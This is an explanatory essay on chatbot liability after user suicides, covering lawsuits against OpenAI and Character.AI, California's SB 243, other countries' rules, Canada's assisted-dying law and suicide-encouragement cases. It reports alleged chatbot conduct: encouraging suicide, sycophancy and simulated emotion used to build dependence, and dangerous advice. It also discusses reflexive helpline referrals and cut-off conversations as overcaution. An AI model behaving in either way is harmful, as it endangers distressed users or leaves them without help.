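Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that the plaintiffs in the Florida shooting case argue OpenAI is itself an "information content provider", Section 230's term for anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the material. They seem right about ordinary replies, which don't exist until the model generates them. Section 230's protection might still cover a passage that a chatbot copies from a website. Human authors also learn from other people's writing, which would weaken any argument by OpenAI that its model's replies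 are other people's material because the model learned from them. Character.AI's motion in the Setzer case relied on free speech and state law instead, and Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that many of these disputes rest on legal theories that don't depend on Section 230.

Plaintiffs who get past these defences could still lose. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a New York federal ruling against people who said a gambling app had addicted them. The judge dismissed their product claims because New York requires a physical injury. A death meets that requirement, but a similar rule would be a problem for plaintiffs whose only injury was psychological.

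### The state attorneys general

State governments have found a way to avoid the hardest part of the families' cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection act and common law. The Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging his "utter disregard for the risk to human life". On October 14 eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

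*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As examples of harm, they cite replies that promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and simulated emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about the company's tests of autonomous agents.

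A state that sues over misleading claims has to prove that OpenAI said something deceptive, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. That is easier, but the states will need specific statements, since a general promise of safety is vague. The age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app is more concrete. OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations could help either side. The states can ask why OpenAI hadn't said so earlier, and OpenAI can reply that it had told everyone as of that date.

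Bloomberg Law reported when the Raines sued that OpenAI says its top priority is making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". Nine state courts could now judge similar claims differently, which gives OpenAI a reason to settle. Bernard and Hendrix compare the suits to the states' earlier case against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August 2026.

### California's SB 243

Lawsuits come after someone has been harmed, whereas California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, sets duties in advance. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service or similar business tasks, and some video game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition because it remembers users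 and many people treat it as a friend, even though it isn't sold as a companion.

Since January 1, 2026, an operator has had to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include a crisis referral when a user expresses such thoughts;
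- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

An operator without a suicide protocol may not let its companion chatbot talk to users. From July 2027, operators must also file a yearly report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that gives the number of crisis referrals they made and describes their protocols.

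Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. For a death, the actual loss would be far larger. The fixed sum matters more to users who can't put a figure on their harm, and it could add up quickly if a court counted each missing referral as a separate violation. The law leaves other legal claims intact, so a family could also bring a product liability claim.

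Most of the deaths in the lawsuits happened before the law took effect. Mathias Habib died afterwards, but he was in Lebanon, and the law covers chatbots that companies offer to users in California.

The law's effect on similar cases would depend on how seriously courts take the protocol. The referral duty is the easiest to check, but a company could meet it while doing harm. The annual reports will count referrals, so a chatbot that gives a helpline number and then answers a dangerous question would still raise its operator's count. The break reminder might interrupt a teenager's long late-night conversation, but the law doesn't require it for an adult such as Zane Shamblin. Only the duty to prevent harmful content addresses the families' worst allegations, and the law leaves each company to write its own protocol for it.

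### New York, the United Kingdom and Australia

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, slightly before California's. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services. The chatbot must remind adults as well as minors every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

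The United Kingdom relies on its Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires services to deal with illegal content, including encouragement of suicide, and to keep other harmful material from children. Parliament wrote the act for social media and search engines. It covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output with each other, but one that does neither could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

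Australia's age rules go further. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots must keep sexual content and material that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children, which can require companies to check users' ages. The eSafety Commissioner can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. She can also demand information about a company's safeguards, so she doesn't have to rely on bereaved families finding chat transcripts.

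### Would more liability make chatbots worse?

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that this pressure could leave suicidal people worse off. They reason that a company can't know which conversations will precede a death, so if it may be liable for any of them, it will prefer the replies that are easiest to defend in court. Its chatbot will give the 988 crisis line number at the first mention of sadness, or end the conversation. Some users will feel ashamed or brushed off and stop confiding. Others will move to places with less oversight, as Miers and Yeh say happened when social media companies began hiding posts about suicide.

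They also expect liability to discourage research, because a company that gets better at holding these conversations will hold more of them, and some of those users will die. They suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield like Section 230 and fund better detection, as a Pennsylvania proposal would do for veterans. They are especially worried about a New York bill that would bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. Techdirt supports them by pointing out that, before Section 230, a court ruling exposed an online service that moderated its forums to more liability than one that left its forums alone.

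They have real evidence on their side. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s also shut out any teenagers the chats were helping, and the automatic cutoffs that the Raine and Carrier suits ask for could do the same to other users. Even a company that wins its case may spend years handing over documents.

But their description of the law is too bleak. SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not at every sign of distress, and it doesn't require the company to end the chat. It allows damages for violations of those duties, not for every conversation that someone later connects with a death. Negligence law also requires only reasonable care. A company whose chatbot responded well and whose user still died should have a good defence.

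The record since the first suits doesn't fit their prediction very well either. Newer models did better in Transluce's simulations, and in tests by Nepal and colleagues they repeated referrals less than older models did, so companies facing lawsuits had not simply made their chatbots give out the helpline number. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from fear of liability, since bad publicity and better technology also contributed to it.

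The comparison with Section 230 is the weakest part of their case. That law protects a forum from liability for what strangers write, but the strangers remain responsible. If a company had the same protection for its own chatbot's replies, nobody would be responsible for them. One Techdirt reader commented that a physical product which occasionally talked people into suicide would be taken off the shelves at once. Narrower protection would be easier to defend. It could cover companies that keep talking to users in distress and submit their chatbots to independent testing, but not those whose chatbots encourage suicide or explain how to do it.

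Miers and Yeh have a stronger argument about detection. The 377 flagged messages are among the Raines' best evidence, and a cynical lawyer might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer legally if it had flagged none. Liability alone could therefore give companies a reason not to detect suicidal messages. A law like SB 243 removes some of that incentive because it requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which they can't do reliably without detection software.

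## How medical assistance in dying works in Canada

Canada's Parliament wrote the procedure for medical assistance in dying (MAID) into criminal law, whereas California lets each chatbot company write its own protocol for suicidal users. A clinician who fails to follow the MAID safeguards can face up to five years in prison, according to the Criminal Law Notebook, an online legal reference. Killing a person who asks to die is still generally a crime in Canada. The 2016 law states that nobody can consent to their own killing, but it exempts doctors and nurse practitioners who provide MAID according to the rules.

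The exemption goes back to *Carter v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2015. Gloria Taylor, one of the people challenging the ban on assisted suicide, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The government defended the ban as protection for vulnerable people who might be persuaded to die in a moment of weakness. The judges accepted that aim but found that the ban also applied to people who weren't vulnerable. They reasoned that it could also shorten lives, because someone who expected to become paralysed might die by suicide early, while still able to act. They held that the ban could not apply to a competent adult who clearly consents and whose grievous and irremediable condition causes intolerable suffering.

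Parliament legalised MAID in June 2016, but only for people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". A Quebec judge struck down that limit in 2019 in a case brought by Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome. In response, Parliament passed *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2021), which opened MAID to people who are not near death and added safeguards for them. Officials use "Track 1" for requests from people whose death is reasonably foreseeable and "Track 2" for all others.

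### One request, step by step

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer asks her doctor for MAID. Under the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as amended, she must:

- be at least 18 and capable of making decisions about her health;
- be eligible for publicly funded health care in Canada, which rules out most visitors;
- have a grievous and irremediable medical condition;
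- ask voluntarily, without outside pressure;
- give informed consent after hearing how her suffering could be relieved, including through palliative care.

A patient's condition is "grievous and irremediable" only if it meets three tests. She must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, and her capabilities must be in an advanced state of irreversible decline. She must also have physical or psychological suffering that she finds intolerable and that can't be relieved in any way she considers acceptable. Clinicians judge the illness and the decline, but the last test depends largely on her own view, so she doesn't have to try another round of chemotherapy to qualify if she finds it unacceptable.

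A patient signs and dates a written request in front of an independent witness after a clinician has told her that her condition qualifies. The witness can't be someone who expects to inherit from her or who owns the home where she lives. A paid carer may be the witness, unless they are assessing her as a clinician. If she can't hold a pen, another adult who won't benefit from her death can sign for her, in her presence and at her direction.

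Two clinicians must then agree that she meets every criterion. One is the doctor or nurse practitioner who will provide MAID, and the other gives a written opinion. Neither may supervise or mentor the other, benefit from her death beyond normal pay, or have any other tie that would affect their objectivity. They must tell her that she can withdraw at any time and in any way, which could be as simple as shaking her head.

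The law sets no minimum wait in her case. It originally required ten days between the request and the death, but Parliament dropped this requirement for Track 1 in 2021. Immediately before the procedure, the clinician must give her another chance to withdraw her request and must obtain her express consent.

People who expect to lose capacity might choose an earlier date than they want because of the final consent requirement. To avoid this, a Track 1 patient whom both clinicians have approved can sign an arrangement that waives final consent if she loses capacity before an agreed day. If she then refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, the waiver is void and the clinician must stop. Involuntary reactions to being touched don't count as resistance, so the clinician may have to judge whether a patient who can no longer explain herself is refusing or reacting involuntarily.

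The Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* lists doctors, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians among those who must file reports afterwards. They must also report many requests that did not end in MAID, including why a patient withdrew, if they know the reason.

### When death is not near

The law requires more safeguards for someone who may live for decades, such as a 60-year-old man with multiple sclerosis. If neither assessor is an expert in the condition that causes his suffering, they must consult a clinician who is. They must tell him about other help, such as counselling, disability support and palliative care where appropriate, and offer him consultations with the people who provide it. Both assessors must discuss with him the available ways to relieve his suffering and agree that he has seriously considered them.

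At least 90 clear days must also pass between the start of his first assessment and his death. If the assessment starts on March 1, the earliest possible date is May 31. The 90 days are a minimum period for assessing him, not a wait after approval, so he could be approved on day 85 and die a week later. The assessors can shorten the period if they have finished their assessments and both believe he is about to lose the capacity to consent.

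A patient who has "seriously considered" a treatment can still refuse it. Dutch law is stricter, since doctor and patient must both conclude that there is no reasonable alternative. An offer of a consultation also doesn't guarantee help, as a patient might see a housing worker within the 90 days and then wait two years for an accessible flat.

### How assessors judge capacity and pressure

Assessors start by presuming, as the law usually does, that the patient has capacity. They ask the patient to explain in their own words what the illness is, what is likely to happen without MAID, what treatments are available and why those aren't acceptable. The patient must be able to apply the facts to their own life as well as repeat them. Someone who can recite the survival figures for a cancer but insists that the scans belong to another person would probably be found to lack capacity.

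An unusual choice is not evidence of incapacity. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the right of a man with bipolar disorder to refuse medication. It held that a patient need not agree with the doctor's diagnosis, but must be able to recognise that the condition may be affecting them. Capacity can vary with infection, pain or medication, so an assessor may need to return another day.

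Lack of capacity was the most common reason for refusing MAID in 2024, according to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). Clinicians cited this reason for 425 of the 1,327 people they found ineligible. It accounted for nearly half of the refusals in Track 1, probably because many people ask when they are already close to death and confused.

To judge whether a request is voluntary, assessors talk to the patient, often alone, and may also talk to relatives, read the medical records and consult other professionals. They most often used three kinds of evidence, but in 21 percent of Track 1 cases and 13 percent of Track 2 cases they relied on only one. They found a request involuntary in just 45 cases. That could mean outside pressure is rare, or that it is hard to detect in a few meetings. A patient may also feel pressure that no one intends,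 for example if he notices that his daughter is exhausted from caring for him. About half of the people who received MAID in 2024 suffered partly from feeling like a burden.

### A settled request or suicidal ideation

Someone asking for MAID wants to die, or at least accepts death in exchange for relief, so an assessor can't identify suicidal ideation from that wish alone. The eligibility rules don't mention suicidal ideation. Guidance comes from professional bodies and from the Model Practice Standard, which clinicians and other experts wrote with Health Canada's support. Under the standard, assessors should check that a request is clear, fits the person's values and was made during a period of stability, not a crisis.

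Assessors look at how long the person has wanted an assisted death and what prompted the wish. They ask about past suicide attempts and depression, and whether the wish fades when the pain is under control or a family quarrel ends. A woman who has given the same reasons at four meetings over three months is easier to approve than a man who first asked on the night his wife left. That man needs someone to stay with him that night and may also need to see a psychiatrist.

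Stability is good evidence but not proof, because suicidal thoughts can last for years and a depressed person can explain calmly and consistently why life is hopeless. Specialists also disagree. Kim, De Vries and Peteet examined 66 Dutch cases of assisted death for psychiatric conditions in 2016 and found that the doctors involved had disagreed in about a quarter of them. Those cases were harder than the ones Canada allows, but a Canadian assessor faces the same problem when a patient with chronic pain is also depressed.

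A mistaken approval is serious even when the person has only weeks to live, but in Track 2 it can take away much more time. A 45-year-old with chronic pain, for example, could lose decades. The median age of Track 2 recipients is 75.9, but about 22 percent of those in 2024, roughly 158 people, were under 65.

### The figures for 2024

The most recent national figures cover 2024. In June 2026, Ireland (2026), in *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*, was still using them as the latest available. Health Canada received 22,535 reports of requests that were resolved that year:

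| Outcome | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track not assessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received MAID | 15,767 | 732 | 0 | 16,499 |
| Died of another cause first | 3,643 | 64 | 310 | 4,017 |
| Found ineligible | 587 | 321 | 419 | 1,327 |
| Withdrew the request | 402 | 116 | 174 | 692 |
| Total | 20,399 | 1,233 | 903 | 22,535 |

Track 2 accounted for 4.4 percent of the MAID deaths. Assessors refused 26 percent of Track 2 requests, compared with 3 percent in Track 1, and applicants withdrew 9 percent, compared with 2 percent. The most common reason for refusing a Track 2 request was that the person wasn't in an advanced state of irreversible decline. These rates exclude the 419 people refused before being assigned to a track. They also miss many informal refusals, since a doctor who turns someone away at the first conversation may never file a report.

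The refusals show that assessors don't approve everyone, but not whether the approvals were right. To find that out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of approved cases without knowing the original decision.

Among people who withdrew their requests, 315 accepted another way to relieve their suffering, most often medication, and 196 decided against MAID after learning more about it. Sixty-eight people withdrew when asked to confirm their consent immediately before the procedure, or about one for every 240 who went ahead.

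Many people are approved for medical assistance in dying but never use it. Of those who died of another cause, 1,661 had never chosen a date. Some may have become too ill to arrange it. But Health Canada cites studies in which approval eased patients' distress because they knew they could stop their suffering if it became unbearable.

MAID accounted for 5.1 percent of deaths in Canada in 2024. The number of MAID deaths rose 6.9 percent from 2023, after annual growth of more than 30 percent from 2020 to 2022. Cancer was the most common condition in Track 1, and neurological diseases were among the most common in Track 2. A clinician administered MAID in every case in 2024, although every province except Quebec also lets patients administer the drugs themselves.

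### Mental illness as the only condition

Canadian law does not currently count a mental illness as an illness for the purposes of MAID. Someone whose only condition is severe depression is therefore ineligible, but someone who also has cancer can qualify because of the cancer, if they have capacity. In practice, the exclusion does not cover dementia, which Health Canada classes as a neurological condition. In 2024, 368 people with dementia received MAID.

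Parliament originally made this exclusion temporary. The 2021 law would have ended it in March 2023, but Parliament postponed that date twice, most recently to March 17, 2027. In June 2026 a committee of MPs and senators recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely, and the government agreed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser introduced Bill C-41 on October 27 (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The bill would remove the exclusion's expiry date.

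In November, MPs voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the justice committee, with nearly 40 Conservatives in favour, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). This was the bill's latest known stage as of early December. If Parliament doesn't pass the bill or another extension by March 17, the exclusion will lapse.

The bill would also tighten the rules for people who have both a mental and a physical illness. The law now requires an irreversible decline in capability but doesn't state what must have caused it, so one could argue that a decline caused by depression counts if the person also has a physical disease. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that a mental illness could no longer satisfy any part of the definition.

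In another respect, the bill would widen access. People with a disease such as Alzheimer's could request MAID in advance, to receive it after they lose capacity, in provinces that pass laws to govern this. The existing waiver requires approval under Track 1 and an agreed day. An advance request would instead describe future circumstances, and clinicians would have to decide when they had arrived. Some Conservatives want separate votes on the two changes, and a Liberal MP who chaired a committee on MAID agrees. Separate votes make sense, since an MP could support one change and oppose the other.

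The main argument for the exclusion is that psychiatrists can't reliably predict who will recover. MAID requires an incurable condition, but some people improve after years of failed treatment. Hopelessness can also be a symptom, so the illness may influence the patient's judgement that no acceptable treatment would help. Opponents of the exclusion reply that doctors make uncertain predictions about physical diseases too, and that a blanket rule excludes even patients who have capacity and have tried everything.

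In *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, Magennis and Carlson (2026) object that a temporary exclusion is effectively becoming permanent. They mention Claire Elyse Brosseau, who has sought MAID for mental illness and challenged the exclusion in court.

Most of the experts who appeared before the committee opposed expansion, but this is weak evidence of what psychiatrists in general think. *Committee expected to recommend path forward on assisted dying for mental illness* (Ritchie, 2026) reported claims that the committee had favoured opponents when it chose its witnesses. The *Dissenting Report* (2026) by three senators on the committee, Moodie, Wallin and Wells, called the process "highly irregular and flawed" and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court.

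Uncertainty about recovery is the stronger argument because it concerns a requirement that already applies to everyone. It justifies refusing most of these requests, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse someone whose illness has resisted every treatment for thirty years. A permanent exclusion is hardest to justify in that person's case.

### Do poverty and loneliness lead people to ask?

In 2022 Amir Farsoud, an Ontario man whose severe back pain might have made him eligible for MAID, told CityNews that he had applied because he was about to lose his home. He gave up the plan after strangers donated more than C$60,000.

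Health Canada reports that people who receive MAID do not come disproportionately from poorer communities. That is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis uses average neighbourhood income, which can miss poor people living in wealthier areas. Track 1 cases also make up most of any national total, so the total can hide a difference in Track 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of Track 1 recipients and 30 percent of Track 2 recipients lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. If Track 2 made up 4 percent of cases, the combined figure would be 20.4 percent. In 2024, Ontario's chief coroner reported that Track 2 recipients were more likely than Track 1 recipients to have lived in the province's most deprived areas.

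Clinicians listed loneliness as a source of suffering for 45 percent of Track 2 recipients and 22 percent of Track 1 recipients. Health Canada notes that it was never the only source, and that lonely people had more kinds of suffering on average. But the lists don't show which source was decisive. Someone might bear pain and dependence for years and ask to die only after losing a friend who visited regularly.

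Providers reply that nobody qualifies by being poor or lonely, because assessors must also find a grievous and irremediable condition. The philosophers Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin went further in 2023, arguing that refusing MAID to people who suffer in unjust conditions only adds to the harm when those conditions won't improve soon. Their argument is strongest if help is out of reach. In Farsoud's case, help arrived within weeks, once people knew about him, but a clinician has no comparable way to find someone a home.

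### Disability

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities urged Canada in 2025 to repeal Track 2. Many disabled Canadians share its objection. Someone who isn't dying and wants to end their life normally gets suicide prevention, but a disabled person in the same position may get an assessment for MAID. Critics believe this treats disabled lives as less worth saving. Supporters answer that Truchon and Gladu were disabled themselves and went to court because the old rule denied them a choice that other suffering people had.

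In 2024, 61.5 percent of Track 2 recipients who answered the question identified themselves as disabled, compared with 31.6 percent in Track 1. But Track 2 requires a serious and incurable condition and an advanced decline, so nearly everyone in it would be disabled by most definitions. These figures don't settle the argument because they mainly measure how people describe themselves.

According to Health Canada, 0.1 percent of all recipients of medical assistance in dying (MAID) needed disability support and did not receive it. This is hard to reconcile with the general population, in which nearly half of disabled people report an unmet need for health services. MAID recipients may be better supported because they are already in close contact with doctors. The figure may also be too low, because clinicians may miss needs they cannot meet and some patients may have stopped asking for support.

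### When the clinician raises it first

Veterans Affairs Canada found that one of its employees had inappropriately raised medical assistance in dying with several veterans who had contacted it for help. The department called this unacceptable. The employee was not a clinician and clearly should not have mentioned it.

The Canadian Association of MAID Assessors and Providers advises clinicians to mention MAID to patients who might qualify, if it fits what they know of the patient's values and goals. It reasons that informed consent requires knowledge of every lawful option, and that patients who read less or have no family doctor may not know about MAID. Parliament made clear in 2016 that health professionals may give information about lawful MAID without committing the crime of counselling suicide.

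Critics answer that a suggestion from a doctor is never neutral. A patient who hoped to hear about a new treatment may conclude that the doctor has given up. New Zealand therefore forbids health professionals to raise assisted dying first. This protects frightened patients but leaves some who would want assisted dying uninformed. A reasonable compromise would be for clinicians to ask what the patient fears and hopes for, discuss treatment and support, and mention MAID only if the patient's answers give them reason to, though others could not easily check whether they had such a reason.

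### Uneven oversight

Review happens after the death and varies by province. Ontario's coroner and British Columbia's oversight unit examine the paperwork for every case. Canada has no national body that approves requests in advance, unlike Spain, where regional commissions do.

O'Neill (2026), in *Thousands of errors found in B.C. MAiD cases, internal report shows*, describes a government document on mistakes that doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists made in British Columbia in 2024. The total is large for a province that had about 3,000 MAID deaths that year, but it needs a breakdown because a late form and a missing second assessment would each count as one error. A journalist reported in 2024 that Ontario's coroner's office had recorded more than 400 apparent breaches of the rules since 2018 and had referred none to the police. The office generally handles minor breaches by contacting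 and educating the clinician, which is sensible for a missing date but not enough if the patient may have been ineligible.

Ontario's review committee published a case that is more troubling than either total. Mrs. B, a woman in her eighties, asked for MAID, then told an assessor that she wanted palliative care instead because of her personal and religious values. Her husband was exhausted from looking after her, and she could not get a hospice bed. He asked for an urgent new assessment, and a different assessor approved her. The original assessor objected and asked to see her the next day, but a third assessor also approved her, and she received MAID that evening. She may have sincerely changed her mind, but waiting until the morning would have given someone time to ask her again and perhaps find her a bed.

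Her case also exposes a gap in the rule that two assessors must agree, because a patient who is refused can legally seek another opinion. Suppose each assessor would wrongly approve a particular ineligible patient 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. With exactly two assessors, the chance that both approve is 1 percent. If the patient can see up to four and needs any two approvals, it rises to about 5 percent. Another opinion also helps eligible patients who were wrongly refused, so a ban would go too far. Requiring the new assessor to speak to the one who refused would add little work.

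According to Health Canada, 102 of the 2,266 clinicians who provided MAID in 2024 handled 38 percent of the Track 1 cases, or about 59 each. They probably know the rules better than a family doctor who handles one case a year, but if one of them approves requests too readily, many patients are affected.

### Oregon's narrower law

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, covers only adults whom two doctors expect to die within six months. This limit would exclude everyone in Canada's Track 2. It would also exclude some people in Track 1, since a death can be "reasonably foreseeable" without a prognosis of any particular length. The patient normally makes two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and a written one before two witnesses. If either doctor suspects that a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, the patient must see a psychiatrist or psychologist.

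The patient must also take the drug themselves, after a doctor has prescribed it. In Oregon in 2024, 607 people received prescriptions under the act and 376 people died under it, about 1 percent of all deaths in the state. Some of those who died had received their prescriptions in earlier years, but every year many people get a prescription and never use it.

Oregon's act requires patients to take the lethal drug themselves, and this deliberate step strongly protects them against a doctor who misjudges their wishes. But the requirement excludes people whose disease has left them physically unable to do so, and someone with ALS may feel forced to act early, a problem that also troubled the judges in *Carter*. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the patient's state of mind on the day. In Canada, a clinician must be present and ask for final consent, unless the patient has waived it.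 In Oregon, the last assessment may have taken place months earlier, and the patient can take the drug at home with no doctor present.

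## Where the law separates information, encouragement and assistance

Section 241 of Canada's Criminal Code makes encouraging a suicide and helping with one separate offences, and Parliament exempted medical assistance in dying (MAID) only from the offence of helping. A doctor who follows the MAID rules may therefore prescribe drugs that an eligible patient takes to end her life, but he could go to prison for up to 14 years if he urged her to take them.

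### Canada's section 241

One paragraph of the section applies to anyone who "counsels a person to die by suicide" or who "abets" a suicide, and another to anyone who "aids a person to die by suicide". These acts are crimes "whether suicide ensues or not", so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the words or the help caused a death. The Government of Canada lists this wording as unchanged from June 2016 to at least June 21, 2026.

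Under the Code, counselling includes procuring, soliciting and inciting. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Hamilton* (2005) that counselling means deliberately encouraging or actively inducing someone, so a text that only describes how to do something isn't enough. The case was about a man who sold computer files with instructions for crimes. The person counselling must also intend the result or consciously disregard a substantial and unjustified risk of it. *Hamilton* was about counselling crimes, and suicide has not been a crime in Canada since 1972, but a judge interpreting section 241 would probably start from the same definition.

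Aiding means giving practical help, such as supplying the means. Until 2016 the Code grouped aiding with abetting ("aids or abets"), as the Government of Canada's older text shows. When Parliament legalised MAID, it grouped abetting, which usually means encouraging an act, with counselling instead. The exemption for aiding protects the clinician who prescribes the drugs, the pharmacist who dispenses them, and a relative who helps the patient take them at the patient's explicit request. It still applies if they make a reasonable mistake about the facts. A separate exemption from the law of homicide covers clinicians who administer the drugs themselves, but neither exemption allows anyone to persuade a patient to die.

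Section 241 also has a clause under which doctors, nurse practitioners, psychologists, therapists, social workers and other health professionals commit no offence if they tell someone about lawful MAID. The clause begins "For greater certainty", a phrase Canadian drafters use to confirm what the law already means. Leaving librarians off the list therefore doesn't make it a crime for them to hand out a leaflet about MAID. A chatbot's accurate summary of the eligibility rules would not be counselling either, though it might be a poor answer to someone in a crisis.

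### California's section 401

Anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" another person's suicide commits the same felony under section 401 of California's Penal Code, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 401* (2026). Prosecutors may not use the section against people who comply with the End of Life Option Act, which lets terminally ill adults request a lethal prescription. That exemption took effect in January 2019, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

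Canada treats MAID as a permitted form of aiding suicide. California goes further, because actions that comply with its act don't legally count as suicide or assisted suicide "for any purpose", according to the California Legislature's (2017) summary of the amendment. The state's exemption covers advice and encouragement as well as aid. But the act makes it a separate felony to coerce or unduly influence a patient to request or take the drug, which narrows the difference between the two laws.

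Several families have used this criminal law in their civil suits against OpenAI. Of the first eight cases that lawyers asked to coordinate, the four over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Amaurie Lacey and Joe Ceccanti alleged a violation of section 401. These suits rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which a court presumes a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter, according to the petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that published the petition, cautions that such petitions are naturally partisan.

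In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Alice Carrier's mother instead cites section 401 under California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. The same part of the complaint accuses OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence. So the company allegedly both offered therapy it wasn't qualified to give and encouraged suicide, two very different things that people call "counselling".

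A win on either theory would not convict OpenAI of a crime, and the family would need to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. It would still have to show that OpenAI violated section 401, which California's courts have read narrowly. Parents who sued over Ozzy Osbourne's records in the 1980s also relied on that section, and the appeal court said it requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. ChatGPT's replies to one user are much closer to participation than a record is, but intention is harder to show.

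### Melchert-Dinkel: encouragement as protected speech

In the United States, the First Amendment can protect even cruel speech. The leading case on suicide is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel posed on internet forums as a compassionate, suicidal young nurse. He befriended Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old Englishman, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa. He encouraged both to die, recommended a method, falsely promised to die too and tried to persuade them to let him watch. Drybrough died by suicide in 2005 and Kajouji in 2008.

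At the time, Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The trial judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had advised and encouraged both victims, and convicted him on two counts.

On appeal, the state argued that his messages fell within three established exceptions to free speech. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected each of them:

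- Speech that forms part of a crime has no protection, but suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada.
- A state may punish incitement to imminent lawless action, but suicide was not lawless action, for the same reason.
- Fraud usually involves lying to gain something of value, and Melchert-Dinkel had gained no money or similar benefit.

The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, a test that lets a state restrict protected speech only for a compelling reason and with a narrowly drawn law. They agreed that preserving life is a compelling reason. They upheld the ban on assisting because it covered only speech or conduct that gives a particular person what they need to carry out a suicide. Words alone can qualify, including instructions on a method. But the judges struck out "advises" and "encourages" as too broad. Those words could cover, for example, a daughter who tells her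 dying father that she would understand if he ended his life.

The case went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. An appeal court later upheld only the Drybrough conviction.

One justice would have gone further than the majority and protected even assistance that consisted only of speech, according to Verdict's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014). Dorf on Law's *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014), by contrast, concludes that the majority was wrong to strike down part of the law.

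Courts can apply the distinction between instruction and encouragement fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to which speech is more dangerous. In his last message to Melchert-Dinkel, Drybrough wrote that he still hoped things might change and that he wasn't ready. A person in that state may be able to find instructions in many places, while pressure from someone he trusts is rarer and could do more harm. Many of the families suing chatbot companies complain mainly about validation and encouragement, the kind of speech the Minnesota court protected. Its decision doesn't bind judges in California, where the ban on encouraging suicide remains in force.

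### Commonwealth v. Carter: pressure as manslaughter

Five years later, in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld a conviction based on pressure by text and phone. The case is unrelated to *Carter v. Canada*, the 2015 decision that led to MAID.

Michelle Carter was 17 and her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, was 18 when he died by suicide in July 2014. They rarely met and communicated mostly by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times before, and each time he had stopped or looked for help. At first Carter urged him to get professional treatment, but in the weeks before his death she helped him plan his suicide, told him that his family would cope, reproached him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it.

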